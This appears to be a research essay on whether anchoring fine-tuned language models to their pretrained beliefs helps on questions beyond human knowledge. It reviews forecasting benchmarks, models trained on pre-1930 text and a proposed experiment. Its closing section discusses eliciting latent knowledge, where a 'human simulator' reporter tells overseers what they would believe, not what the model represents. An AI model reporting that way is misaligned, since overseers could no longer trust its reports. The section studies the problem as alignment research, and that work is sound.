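These results are very weak evidence about anchoring. Epoch AI tested finished models and reports no runs of their base models. OpenAI has not named its model or published the prompts, and accounts of its release don't describe what the base model could do or whether a KL penalty limited what the trained model learned. The base model might have produced some of these proofs once in a thousand attempts, or it might have had no realistic chance of producing any.

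### Situations that no human has faced

An anchor penalizes a new answer less if the base model was uncertain. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that an ideal predictor of human behaviour must be uncertain in situations unlike any in its training data. It must give a meaningful probability even to actions that the people it imitates would never take, because their past behaviour doesn't rule those actions out. The argument concerns an idealized Bayesian predictor, but in their tests Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, also tended not to rule out simple behaviours.

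Suppose that in an unfamiliar situation the base model gives the correct answer a probability of one in a thousand instead of one in a million. With a β of 0.1 and a reward of 1, the correct answer's final probability is 96% instead of 2%. The penalty restrains the learner much less, but the base model also guides it less, because many wrong answers start with a similar probability.

Some questions beyond human knowledge are still familiar situations in Cohen and colleagues' sense, such as famous open problems that people have written about for decades. A base model trained on those attempts may put nearly all its probability on approaches that have already failed, and a penalty for departing from it would then discourage the learner from trying anything else. If so, anchoring would hinder the learner most on the problems people have worked on longest, and would matter little in a field that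 hardly anyone has written about.

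## Evidence from predictions of scientific results that were not yet known

The positions first disagree about whether a model trained on human text can hold true beliefs that none of the text's writers held. Researchers can test this by asking a model to predict the result of an experiment that nobody had reported by the date of the model's latest training text. A correct prediction isn't conclusive, because the result may have leaked into the training text, or the success may come from later fine-tuning or a search engine. Tests of anchoring are most informative when they use a base model that can't search, but few studies do.

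### What a literature can imply

The standard example of implied knowledge is Swanson's proposal, in *Fish oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome. There were roughly 2,000 articles on the syndrome and 1,000 on dietary fish oil, and both groups dealt with blood viscosity, platelet clumping and the reactivity of blood vessels. In 1988 researchers at Albany Medical College reported a controlled trial of fish oil in 32 Raynaud's patients and concluded that it may help them tolerate cold. Swanson later cited the trial as support for his hypothesis, which he said nobody had proposed before.

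One small trial supports the treatment only modestly, but the case shows that a literature can imply something none of its authors believed. It doesn't show that a model trained on that literature would believe it. *Toward discovery support systems* (Gordon and Lindsay, 1996) reproduced the discovery with the help of computer searches. *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications* (Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to recover it semi-automatically from statements extracted from the articles. Both teams knew which connection they were looking for. Two literatures of this size share many terms, and most of the connections between them presumably lead to no discovery, so a fair test has to start before anyone knows which connection is right.

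### Ranking compounds before anyone had tested them

Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, ran such a test on thermoelectrics, materials that turn temperature differences into electricity. They trained Word2vec, a small neural network that predicts which words occur near a given word, on about 3.3 million scientific abstracts. The network represents each word as a list of 200 numbers, called a word vector, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. They then ranked compounds by how well their vectors matched the one for "thermoelectric".

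This ranking estimates how likely a compound is to appear in an abstract alongside the word "thermoelectric", even if the two have never appeared together. It is therefore a prediction about text, like a base model's, made without fine-tuning or search. One highly ranked compound, CsAgGa₂Se₄, tends to occur near "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "photovoltaic applications", which tend to occur near "thermoelectric". As in the inference about fish oil, the link runs through intermediate terms.

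To see whether the rankings predicted later work, the researchers made 18 collections of abstracts, each ending in a different year from 2001 to 2018, and listed the top 50 untested compounds for each. Listed compounds were on average eight times as likely as random untested ones to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. The top five from abstracts published before 2009 included CuGaTe₂, which was reported as a thermoelectric in 2012 and is now among the best thermoelectrics known. Two others took eight or nine years to attract attention. Nobody had studied the remaining two, which contain toxic or expensive elements, by the time the paper came out.

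The factor of eight overstates the achievement. It drops to three against random compounds with a calculated band gap, which a specialist would check for early on. It also depends on which compounds scientists chose to study, and those choices reflect fashion as well as whether a compound works. A separate check against physical calculations eases this second concern. The ten highest-ranked untested compounds with available data had an average power factor (one component of thermoelectric performance) 3.6 times that of untested compounds generally, and 2.4 times that of known thermoelectrics.

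This is reasonable evidence of implied knowledge, though the inferences were short. A materials scientist who looked at any one of these compounds could probably have made the same connection, but the method had the advantage of covering thousands of them.

### Telling real abstracts from altered ones

BrainBench, a test built by Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, comes closest to measuring a base model's beliefs about unknown results. It uses abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each of 200 cases, a neuroscientist changed the results in an abstract but left the background and methods alone, for example by turning "decreases" into "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. The task is to pick the real abstract. (GPT-4 wrote another 100 cases, which gave similar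 results.)

The models didn't answer in words. The researchers computed the perplexity of each version, which is higher the less probable the text is under the model:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here t is the number of tokens, and each probability depends on the tokens before it. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice. The differences can be tiny. If two 250-token versions differ in one word, with a probability of 0.6 in one and 0.4 in the other, and every other token is equally probable in both, their perplexities differ by 0.16%.

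Fifteen models averaged 81.4% on this test, where guessing would score 50%. The 171 neuroscience experts averaged 63.4%, or 66.2% counting only the fifth of answers with the highest self-rated expertise. Models with seven billion parameters did about as well as larger ones.

Specialists with more time might close much of this gap. The experts answered online, and the researchers excluded anyone who admitted to using outside sources. Pooling the experts' answers would also help. If nine people are each right 63.4% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 80% of the time. Real experts share some errors, so nine might not be enough, but pooled knowledge could explain the size of the models' advantage.

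Luo and colleagues checked in several ways whether the models had already seen the test abstracts. They compared each abstract's perplexity with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it, because a text that is hard to compress but has low perplexity has probably been memorized. The Gettysburg Address fitted this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts didn't. This is limited evidence, because for models with known training data, scientific articles gave similar results whether or not they were in that data. Two other checks are more convincing. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023, which were more likely to have circulated beforehand, than on later ones. A small model trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, with the test items left out, also beat the experts.

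Another possible leak, through the background section of the abstract, is harder to rule out. Scientists write the background after they know the result, and may mention only what the result makes relevant. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so awkward wording in those sentences can't explain the scores. But the models would also do worse without the background if it hints at the result. The researchers were aware of this danger, since they instructed GPT-4 to avoid edits that the rest of the abstract would give away.

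Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, consider BrainBench easy because even a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model scores over 80%. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) gives a more general reason for caution, having found that single words and pairs of words can predict the answers to a range of other benchmarks. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on reversed scientific text also excelled at BrainBench, which suggests that the score measures a general ability to pick up patterns. Such patterns can still carry real information about the brain, but a model can score highly without anything like a neuroscientist's understanding.

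Different cases were hard for the experts and the models. The correlation in difficulty was only 0.15 between a model and the experts, compared with 0.75 between two models. Anchoring can benefit from this difference. Averaging the labels with the base model's beliefs can't beat the better of the two on a single two-answer question, but it can over many questions, because the more confident source decides each answer, and on BrainBench both people and models were more accurate when they were more confident. Luo and colleagues' follow-up study, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, reports that combining human and machine judgments on this test beats either alone. It used the cases written by GPT-4, where the gap between people and models was smaller, because a large gap may leave the weaker source with nothing to add.

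### Experiments on people

Survey experiments are a favourable case for a model trained on human text, because the outcome is something that people say. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans would under each condition of an experiment, and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. Across 70 experiments, the predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. Accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies, so leakage is an unlikely explanation. The published version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

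This result seems to reflect pooled knowledge. No single author knows how Americans in general will react to a message, but the training text contains many individual reactions. GPT-4 had also been fine-tuned, so the result is indirect evidence about its pretrained prior.

Other studies of this kind are harder to interpret. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4's forecasts for one large study of emotions and gender had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 economics experiments, with lower accuracy on those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known published work, so the model's training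 data may have included the results.

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025), training on 2.9 million responses from past experiments brought a model's predictions for unseen studies 26% closer to the real distribution of answers. Anchoring the model strongly to its pretrained beliefs would have prevented some of this gain.

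Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, took more care over leakage, testing each model only on results that became public after its developer's stated cut-off date. Economists often register a description of a study before they run it. Vivalt gave these descriptions to six released models that had no search or other tools, and asked how large each effect would be. The largest sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

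GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021 on the 862 questions it was eligible for, with effects measured in standard deviations. Predicting zero every time gave 0.040, and predicting the average effect in the other papers gave 0.035. Some of Astra's error comes from sampling noise in the studies. Where Vivalt could subtract this noise, Astra's error was 0.0145, less than half the 0.0323 from predicting the average. Newer models were only somewhat better than older ones. GPT-5.1's error on the same 862 questions was 0.030 before subtracting noise.

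Vivalt looked for earlier disclosures of the results in places such as seminars and authors' web pages, and asked the models to report any results they remembered. The models reported none for the papers in the sample, though they did for some papers Vivalt had already excluded. Each model still beat the average when Vivalt dropped up to about half of the papers, starting with those it had forecast best. A leak large enough to explain the models' lead therefore seems unlikely.

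It is less clear that the models added anything to what the economists knew, because no human forecasters answered the same questions. Study registrations usually state what the researchers expect to find, and often the effect size they designed the study to detect. A model could predict well by scaling down those expectations, as an experienced economist might. Its predictions would then reflect useful pooled knowledge about how studies turn out, but not a new discovery about any particular treatment.

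### Experiments on AI systems

Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could predict which of two AI research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after the models' cut-off dates. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and able to search older papers, picked the better idea 77% of the time. On 45 pairs in language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for a majority vote of five experts, who each spent about nine minutes per pair.

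Before this fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored only 51.9%, even with search, and other leading models did little better. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing, but it is hard to be sure because they asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and marked inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that was consistent on 70% of pairs and right on 74% of those would also score about 52%. Even so, there was little sign of a useful prior for anchoring to preserve, and the later improvement came from learning true outcomes.

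The fine-tuned system also scored 63.6% on 33 comparisons involving ideas that had never been public, which rules out a leak. The score could still be due to chance, since random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models fine-tuned for a similar task match or beat leading general models, so training on past outcomes still seems to add something that general training leaves out.

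Newer models do better without such lessons. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 predict how much each of many proposed changes would improve an AI system. They compared the predicted ranking with the measured one using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. Without records of earlier experiments, the correlation averaged 0.51 across five kinds of AI development and 0.63 in a separate test on five pretraining setups. Adding records of other experiments to the prompt raised these averages to 0.77 and 0.73.

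In one of the pretraining tests, the proposed change was a variant of a training algorithm called Muon. Similar changes had mostly helped in other setups, and a simple method based on the most similar past experiments predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. But this setup already used Muon. Claude, without seeing any of the records, predicted that the change would worsen the result by 0.035, and the measured worsening was 0.036. The researchers picked this example, so it is little evidence of how often this happens, but Claude does seem to have reached its prediction by combining separate pieces of knowledge.

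The ability varies widely between models. On one setup, the scores of 13 models without records ranged from −0.36 (ranking the changes roughly backwards) to 0.62. There is no human comparison, and an engineer who knew these systems well might have ranked the changes just as accurately.

### Experiments in physics, chemistry and biology

The clearest negative result comes from the natural sciences. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) paid experts to write 405 questions about experiments published after March 2025. The questions asked for a multiple-choice answer, a number, or a description, which graders compared with a list of expected points. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. Any leak of the results would have raised the models' scores, so leakage can't explain why they were low.

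Background notes selected by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points, but notes the models wrote for themselves often lowered it. If the models had learned the relevant facts, they were poor at selecting them. The questions may also have been nearly impossible to answer without running the experiment, in which case the models lacked the necessary knowledge.

The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time, regardless of how predictable they judged an outcome to be. An anchor to beliefs like these would be hard to use well, because the model's stated confidence would not indicate when to trust it over a human label.

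### How much of this belongs to the pretrained prior

The main studies differ in what they tested and in how much help the model had.

| Study | What made the predictions | Information supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tshitoyan and colleagues | Word vectors trained only on abstracts | None | Top picks studied 8 times as often as random compounds |
| Luo and colleagues | Base models and chat models | Rest of the abstract | 81% (experts 63%) |
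| Hewitt and colleagues | GPT-4, already fine-tuned | Survey materials | Correlation of 0.85 |
| Vivalt | Six released models | Study registrations | Best model's squared error 39% below that of a simple average |
| Wen and colleagues | GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on past outcomes | Papers found by search | 64% (experts 49%) |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, a released model | Description of the setup | Rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.63 |
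| Sehwag and colleagues | Fifteen language models | Experimental setup | 14–26% (experts 20%) |

Only the first two studies measured systems trained only to predict text. The released models have since had instruction tuning and often reinforcement learning, which may have improved or worsened their forecasts. Of these tests, only BrainBench compared base models directly with their fine-tuned versions, and the base models were more accurate by roughly two to four percentage points. Luo and colleagues suspect that training a model for conversation interferes with scientific inference.

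This small loss may reflect a change in style rather than a loss of knowledge. BrainBench scores a model by the probabilities it assigns to the text of an abstract, and chat training changes those probabilities for reasons of style as well as substance. A chat model might still name the right result if asked in a prompt.

The evidence on calibration is also mixed. Perplexity differences tracked accuracy on BrainBench, but the models' stated confidence in *SciPredict* did not. This would fit with the experiments by Hu and colleagues, in which instruction tuning damaged calibration. But when Vivalt asked six released models for ranges that should contain the true result 80% of the time, the ranges from five of them contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always ruin calibration, and the kind of question may matter more.

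## Evidence from models trained only on text before a cut-off date

Testing a model by having it predict unpublished results is slow, because new results arrive gradually and soon enter the next model's training text. Researchers can avoid the wait with a cut-off model, a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. If the text ends in 1930, they can test the model on questions answered since then, using answers that none of the text's authors had. Some developers also release the base version, so anyone can measure its beliefs before fine-tuning and then test the effect of anchoring to them.

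Asking a present-day model to ignore what it has read is no substitute for training one only on text from before a cut-off date. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a small test in which an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two rival explanations was the reinterpretation, for example Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's aether theory. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials when the episodes kept their names, but in 48% when the researchers disguised the names, about the 50% expected from guessing. They conclude that the model behaved as though it was recalling the answers. Recall can't be the whole explanation, since the model also scored 83% on two episodes the researchers had constructed, when those kept their names. Disguising names doesn't always work either, as the model picked relativity every time, whether or not the names were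 disguised, perhaps because the episode is famous enough to recognize from its outline.

### talkie, a model from 1930

The best-known cut-off model is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe it as the largest such model they know of.

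They first measured how well the model anticipated later history. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from a *New York Times* feature and computed the model's surprise at each one, in bits per byte:

$$\text{surprise} = -\frac{\log_2 p(\text{text})}{\text{length of the text in bytes}}$$

Average surprise rose after the cut-off, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. For a description 100 bytes long, an increase of 0.1 bits per byte means the model gives the text a probability about 1,000 times lower.

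The rise in surprise suggests that talkie's training text did not imply much of what happened later. But surprise is a crude measure of how well a model can predict events, because a model might give a high probability to people reaching orbit one day but a very low one to the words "Yuri Gagarin". A test built like BrainBench would avoid this problem by pairing each true description with a false one that uses the same names.

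Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement in *A Language Model from 1913*, with a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, as a control. They collected 2,344 dated events from Wikipedia's timelines, from 1700 to 2025. They also trained their own cut-off model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Events became harder for the cut-off models to predict around their respective cut-off dates, while the difficulty for Llama-3.1-8B stayed fairly flat. The way Wikipedia describes later events therefore can't by itself explain the increase. The increase began shortly before each cut-off, possibly because people go on writing about an event for years, so text that ends in 1913 contains little about 1912.

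Levine and colleagues also tested whether cut-off models could write code in Python, a programming language that did not exist in 1930. They gave the models a few example functions and asked for new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, though they improved slowly with scale. Every correct answer was either a one-line program or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that moves each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the function that reverses it by copying the original and changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

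Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. It may be, but a program that copied the example and changed one character at random might also find the minus sign, given enough attempts. Even if the model does understand inverse functions, the prompt supplied the Python and old arithmetic books supplied the idea of undoing an addition. The model combined the two, so the knowledge it needed was closer to implied than to absent.

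For comparison, talkie's developers trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. talkie scored lower on standard tests overall. Leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar in language understanding and numeracy. According to the project's software notes (talkie-lm), the two collections of text also differ considerably in subject matter, so the remaining gap isn't necessarily due to the cut-off date.

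In April 2026 the team was training a larger model, at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, and hoped to release it that summer. By early October there was no sign of a release. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, September 2026) still describes the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

### What later training and prompts add

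Most of the talkie remarks people have quoted come from its chat version, which had further training. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned the base model on question-and-answer pairs built from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Then they used a present-day model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge its answers, and trained it again on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this gave it some modern habits. An earlier version with seven billion parameters wrote in listicles after this process.

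Luo, Shinnick and colleagues measured how much such training changes a model's answers. They described an event and asked each model to explain it and give the year. Under their strict standard, an answer needed the right year and correct information not in the question. The relaxed standard did not require the right year.

| Model | Cut-off | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, relaxed |
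|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 1930 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| talkie, chat | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, larger tuning set | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, chat | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |

Further training raised talkie's strict score about twelvefold. The fine-tuning used old books and then talkie's own answers, so most of this knowledge was probably already in the base model, which had not been trained to answer questions, though some may have come from the conversations with Claude. A base model's wrong answer to a direct question is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge. Such answers are also a poor anchor, because a strong KL penalty on answers to direct questions would have preserved much of the base model's failure to answer.

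GPT-1900 is harder to interpret. Michael Hla trained this model of about 3.3 billion parameters on text from before 1900. According to Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, its instruction tuning used answers that modern language models wrote freely. If the chat version produced an idea from twentieth-century physics, it might have come from those answers, so a fair test would have to show that the base model already favoured the idea. There is little reason to expect much from the base model, which scored 23.9% on a set of school science questions where guessing gives about 25%.

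TypewriterLM's developers tried to keep modern ideas out of this stage. Every word in a training answer had to come from a passage written before 1913 or from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". The restriction didn't cover the instructions. Claude Opus wrote the first thousand, human reviewers checked them for later knowledge, and TypewriterLM learned from them to write the rest. Modern models also helped decide which examples to keep.

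Prompts can bring in later knowledge too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Anyone who writes a prompt for this test already knows the answer. If they mention the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit and the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate, they have picked two useful clues out of thousands of observations, a choice Einstein had to make for himself. A fairer prompt would include the other puzzles physicists were discussing in 1911, most of which had nothing to do with gravity.

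### Old beliefs, and older ones

A single answer from the chat version doesn't establish what the model believes. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks ...* quotes an answer from talkie that rules out a second world war because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". In another user's sample, quoted in Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable*, a world war breaks out in 1936. Both answers may be draws from the same probability distribution. Finding the model's belief would take many samples, or a direct comparison of the probabilities it assigns to the two outcomes.

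Some of the answers are out of date even for 1930. The Decoder reports talkie's forecast that steamships would connect London and New York in ten days by 2026, although the fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five. A cut-off model learns from text written over many decades, so its probabilities mix older views with more recent ones. TypewriterLM's text, for example, comes mostly from the nineteenth century, although its cut-off is 1913. On questions where people had recently learned something, the pretrained prior could easily be worse than the labels an informed person of the time would give, and anchoring to it would then pull the student back towards views that experts had abandoned. Stating the date in the prompt might reduce this problem if the training text contains enough dates for the model to learn from.

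### Leaked text and bad scans

Apparent foresight in a model trained only on text before a cut-off date could also come from later text that slipped into its training data. Old books can have modern introductions or footnotes, and library records can give the wrong date. An earlier version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. The 13-billion-parameter version also picked up some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, even though Levine and colleagues had filtered its training text for anachronisms.

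Luo, Shinnick and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to the way libraries date journals and series. The main date in a library's record may be the year the publication began, so a volume from the 1960s can be mistaken for one from before 1913. As a result, TypewriterLM, which was meant to learn only from text written before 1913, described the American Civil Rights Act of 1964.

The last column of the table may understate leaks, because models fail to recall most events that they should know about. The chat version of talkie recalled 53.3% of earlier events and 0.9% of later ones under the relaxed standard. If leaked events were as easy to recall as earlier ones, this would suggest that leaks cover about 1.7% of later events. The real figure could be higher, because an event mentioned in one stray book is harder to recall than one that appears in hundreds. It could also be lower,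 because a model can sometimes guess correct information from the description. Even a small leak matters in a test of whether a model foresaw one particular discovery.

Scanning errors, by contrast, make cut-off models look less able than they could be. The software that converts scanned pages into text often garbles them. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computation, a model trained on conventional software's output reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning of the output raised this to about 70%. More recent software transcribes pages more accurately, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which could give the model knowledge from after its cut-off date.

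Modern wording also lowers these models' scores. When Luo, Shinnick and colleagues had everyday-reasoning questions rewritten in 1800s prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Tests of these models should therefore use period language, and preferably questions that people of the time asked.

Later cut-off dates avoid many of these problems because recent text was digital from the start. In *SciTBERT*, Gebhart and Funk (2026) trained a separate model for every year from 2013 to 2025 on scientific papers, patents and educational web pages. They also built a new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) for each year, because one built from later text would treat later technical terms as common words. Researchers could use a series like this to check whether the models' answers move in the right direction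 before a discovery is published or change only afterwards. SciTBERT is of limited use for this because its models are small, with 149 million parameters each, and turn documents into lists of numbers for comparison instead of writing text.

### Why a small model's failure proves little

Existing cut-off models are small, and larger models can do things that smaller ones trained in the same way can't. In the test by Lippert and colleagues, for example, GPT-4 forecast the results of a psychology study well and GPT-3.5 did not. Anyone who had tested only GPT-3.5 might have concluded that language models can't predict such results.

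That comparison is discouraging for tests with very early cut-off dates. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model at about the level of GPT-3.5. If useful forecasts appear only above that level, a model with a 1930 cut-off may never produce them, even if its training text supports them. Cut-off dates after 2000 allow for more capable models. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues mention families of models with yearly cut-offs between 2000 and 2024, built mainly for financial research, though the largest of these has only four billion parameters.

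Scale matters less for some tasks. A tiny network trained on abstracts up to a given year produced the word vectors used to rank thermoelectric compounds, so that study was already a successful cut-off test. But the network only had to rank compounds from a list. Proposing a new theory and working out its consequences takes far more ability, so a small model's failure to do that is very weak evidence about what its training text implies. A small model's failure to rank a true hypothesis above a false one would be stronger evidence, though still not conclusive.

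### How to test anchoring on a cut-off model

A student model trained only on text before a cut-off date can be tested on questions whose answers were missing from its pretraining text but are known now. The original weak-to-strong experiments lacked such questions. Nobody seems to have used a cut-off model to test anchoring, although suitable base models are public and the fine-tuning methods are standard.

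The test would start with a base model such as talkie and a large set of disputed claims from before 1931, each with a true and a false version. The labels should contain the mistakes of the period, and could come from old textbooks or from a smaller cut-off model fine-tuned on those textbooks. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of the base model on the labels alone and others with a KL penalty in each direction. They would also average the weights of the copy trained on labels alone with those of the base model. They would then score all of these models, and the original base model, by how often each gives the true version of a claim the higher probability on a separate set of questions. Another copy trained on correct labels would provide the ceiling needed to calculate the PGR.

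Textbooks from around 1900 would be especially useful as a source of labels because their errors fall into two groups. People had corrected some by 1930, so talkie has probably read the right answers, but they corrected others only later. If anchoring helped with the first group but not the second, it would be preserving knowledge that people already had, as in ordinary weak-to-strong experiments. A gain on the second group would be the first direct evidence that anchoring can help on tasks beyond human knowledge.

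The second group should cover different kinds of missing knowledge:

- In 1930 individual doctors had seen lung cancer in smokers, but it took large studies around 1950 to establish the link. Some of the evidence may have been scattered through the earlier text, as pooled knowledge.
- The mathematician David Hilbert expected that there would be a general procedure for deciding whether any statement in a standard system of logic is provable. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved that there is none. Their result is implied knowledge.
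- From the 1920s textbooks usually gave humans 48 chromosomes. The correct number, 46, became clear in 1956 with better laboratory methods, so it was close to absent knowledge.

The choice of questions could ruin the test. Suppose the experts of the period were right in 150 of 200 disputes. A model that always contradicted them would score 100% on a test built only from the 50 famous mistakes, but 25% on the full set. The test should therefore include disputes in which the accepted view survived, in roughly their real proportion. People who don't know the outcomes should choose the disputes, which is hard to arrange for famous cases but possible for obscure ones.

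Hindsight can also affect the choice of λ, the strength of the anchor. If researchers try ten values of λ and report the one that best matches later history, they have used knowledge that no developer would have on a question beyond human knowledge. They should choose λ using only questions that people had settled by 1930, and then keep it fixed.

If the anchored and unanchored models disagree on 15% of questions, the test would need about 470 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy at the usual 5% significance level. The commonly discussed historical episodes number a few dozen at most, so most of the questions would have to come from minor disputes in specialist journals.

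The untouched base model is an essential comparison. If the anchored model beats the unanchored one but not the base model, anchoring has only limited the damage from bad labels. If it beats both, the labels and the prior each contributed something. If the base model is no more accurate than the labels on claims settled after 1930, it had no advantage for anchoring to preserve, at least at that model size. If the base model does well on questions like the chromosome count, where the old text contained little evidence to reason from, the first thing to check is whether later text leaked into its training data.

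## Whether the extra knowledge shows in a model's answers or only in its internals

The test proposed for cut-off models scores each model by the probabilities it gives to answers. A base model could fail that test even if its activations (the numbers its layers compute while processing a question) distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. In that case, a KL penalty would keep the model's answers close to what people usually say. Weight interpolation should help preserve the information in the activations, but it also restores the base model's way of turning that information into answers.

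Suppose a model's last layer can draw on two internal signals. One tracks what people say and gives the truth a probability of 0.1, and the other tracks the evidence and gives the truth a probability of 0.98. The base model's last layer uses only the first signal, and the fine-tuned model's last layer uses only the second. If nothing else has changed, interpolating halfway between the two models averages the two log-odds, and the truth gets a probability of 0.70. But if fine-tuning never made the last layer use the evidence signal, interpolating by any amount won't either, and the information stays in the activations without affecting the answer.

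### Two reporters that agree on every question people can check

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) called the task of getting a model to report such information "eliciting latent knowledge". Suppose developers train a model to answer questions about the vault with the diamond, but can mark only the answers that people can check. A truthful reporter, which answers from what the model represents, gets full marks. So does a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would reach from the camera picture. Their answers differ only when the picture fools people or leaves them unsure, and in those cases nobody can supply a correct label.

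Correct labels don't favour either the truthful reporter or the human simulator, but mistaken labels favour the simulator. If each reporter gives its own answer a probability of 0.95, a human mistake that the simulator reproduces is 19 times as probable under the simulator as under the truthful reporter. Five such labels favour the simulator by 19⁵, or about 2.5 million to one. Halving the weight on the labels reduces this to about 1,600 to one. Anchoring therefore helps only if the pretrained prior already strongly favours the truthful reporter.

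A pretrained model may well lean toward saying what people would say, because pretraining has given it practice at simulating them on nearly every subject. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what humans will think and say, and warn that training them on human labels may bring out human-level answers instead of anything better. On the other hand, reporting the truth takes one step fewer than simulating a person, since the model only has to work out what is happening and not also what a person would make of it. Burns and colleagues also hope that the concepts people care about will be natural ones for a capable model. If so, bringing them out should not require changing the model much, which would be a reason to anchor to its pretrained beliefs.

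A KL penalty may not help a developer choose between the reporters. If the developer computes it only on questions people can check, both reporters give nearly the same answers and get nearly the same penalty. If the developer adds unlabelled hard questions, the penalty is lower for whichever reporter agrees more with the base model, and a base model asked directly mostly writes what a person would.

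### How easily a student can imitate mistakes

The students in the original weak-to-strong experiments were surprisingly bad at simulating their supervisors, and larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues think this may make their results look better than they should. The students were pretrained on a vast amount of human writing but had not learned to imitate small language models, so human mistakes may be much easier for them to copy than a small model's.

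They tested this by constructing supervisors that were easy to imitate. In one experiment, the student was a linear classifier for science questions that used a language model's internal features. The supervisor was a classifier that used only some of those features, so the student could reproduce it exactly. The student hardly improved on its supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

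Another experiment kept the error rate fixed and changed which labels were wrong. When the wrong labels were on the longest prompts, the student learned the errors much faster than it learned an ordinary weak model's errors. The damage therefore depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many, and a human bias that follows a simple pattern could be among the worst cases.

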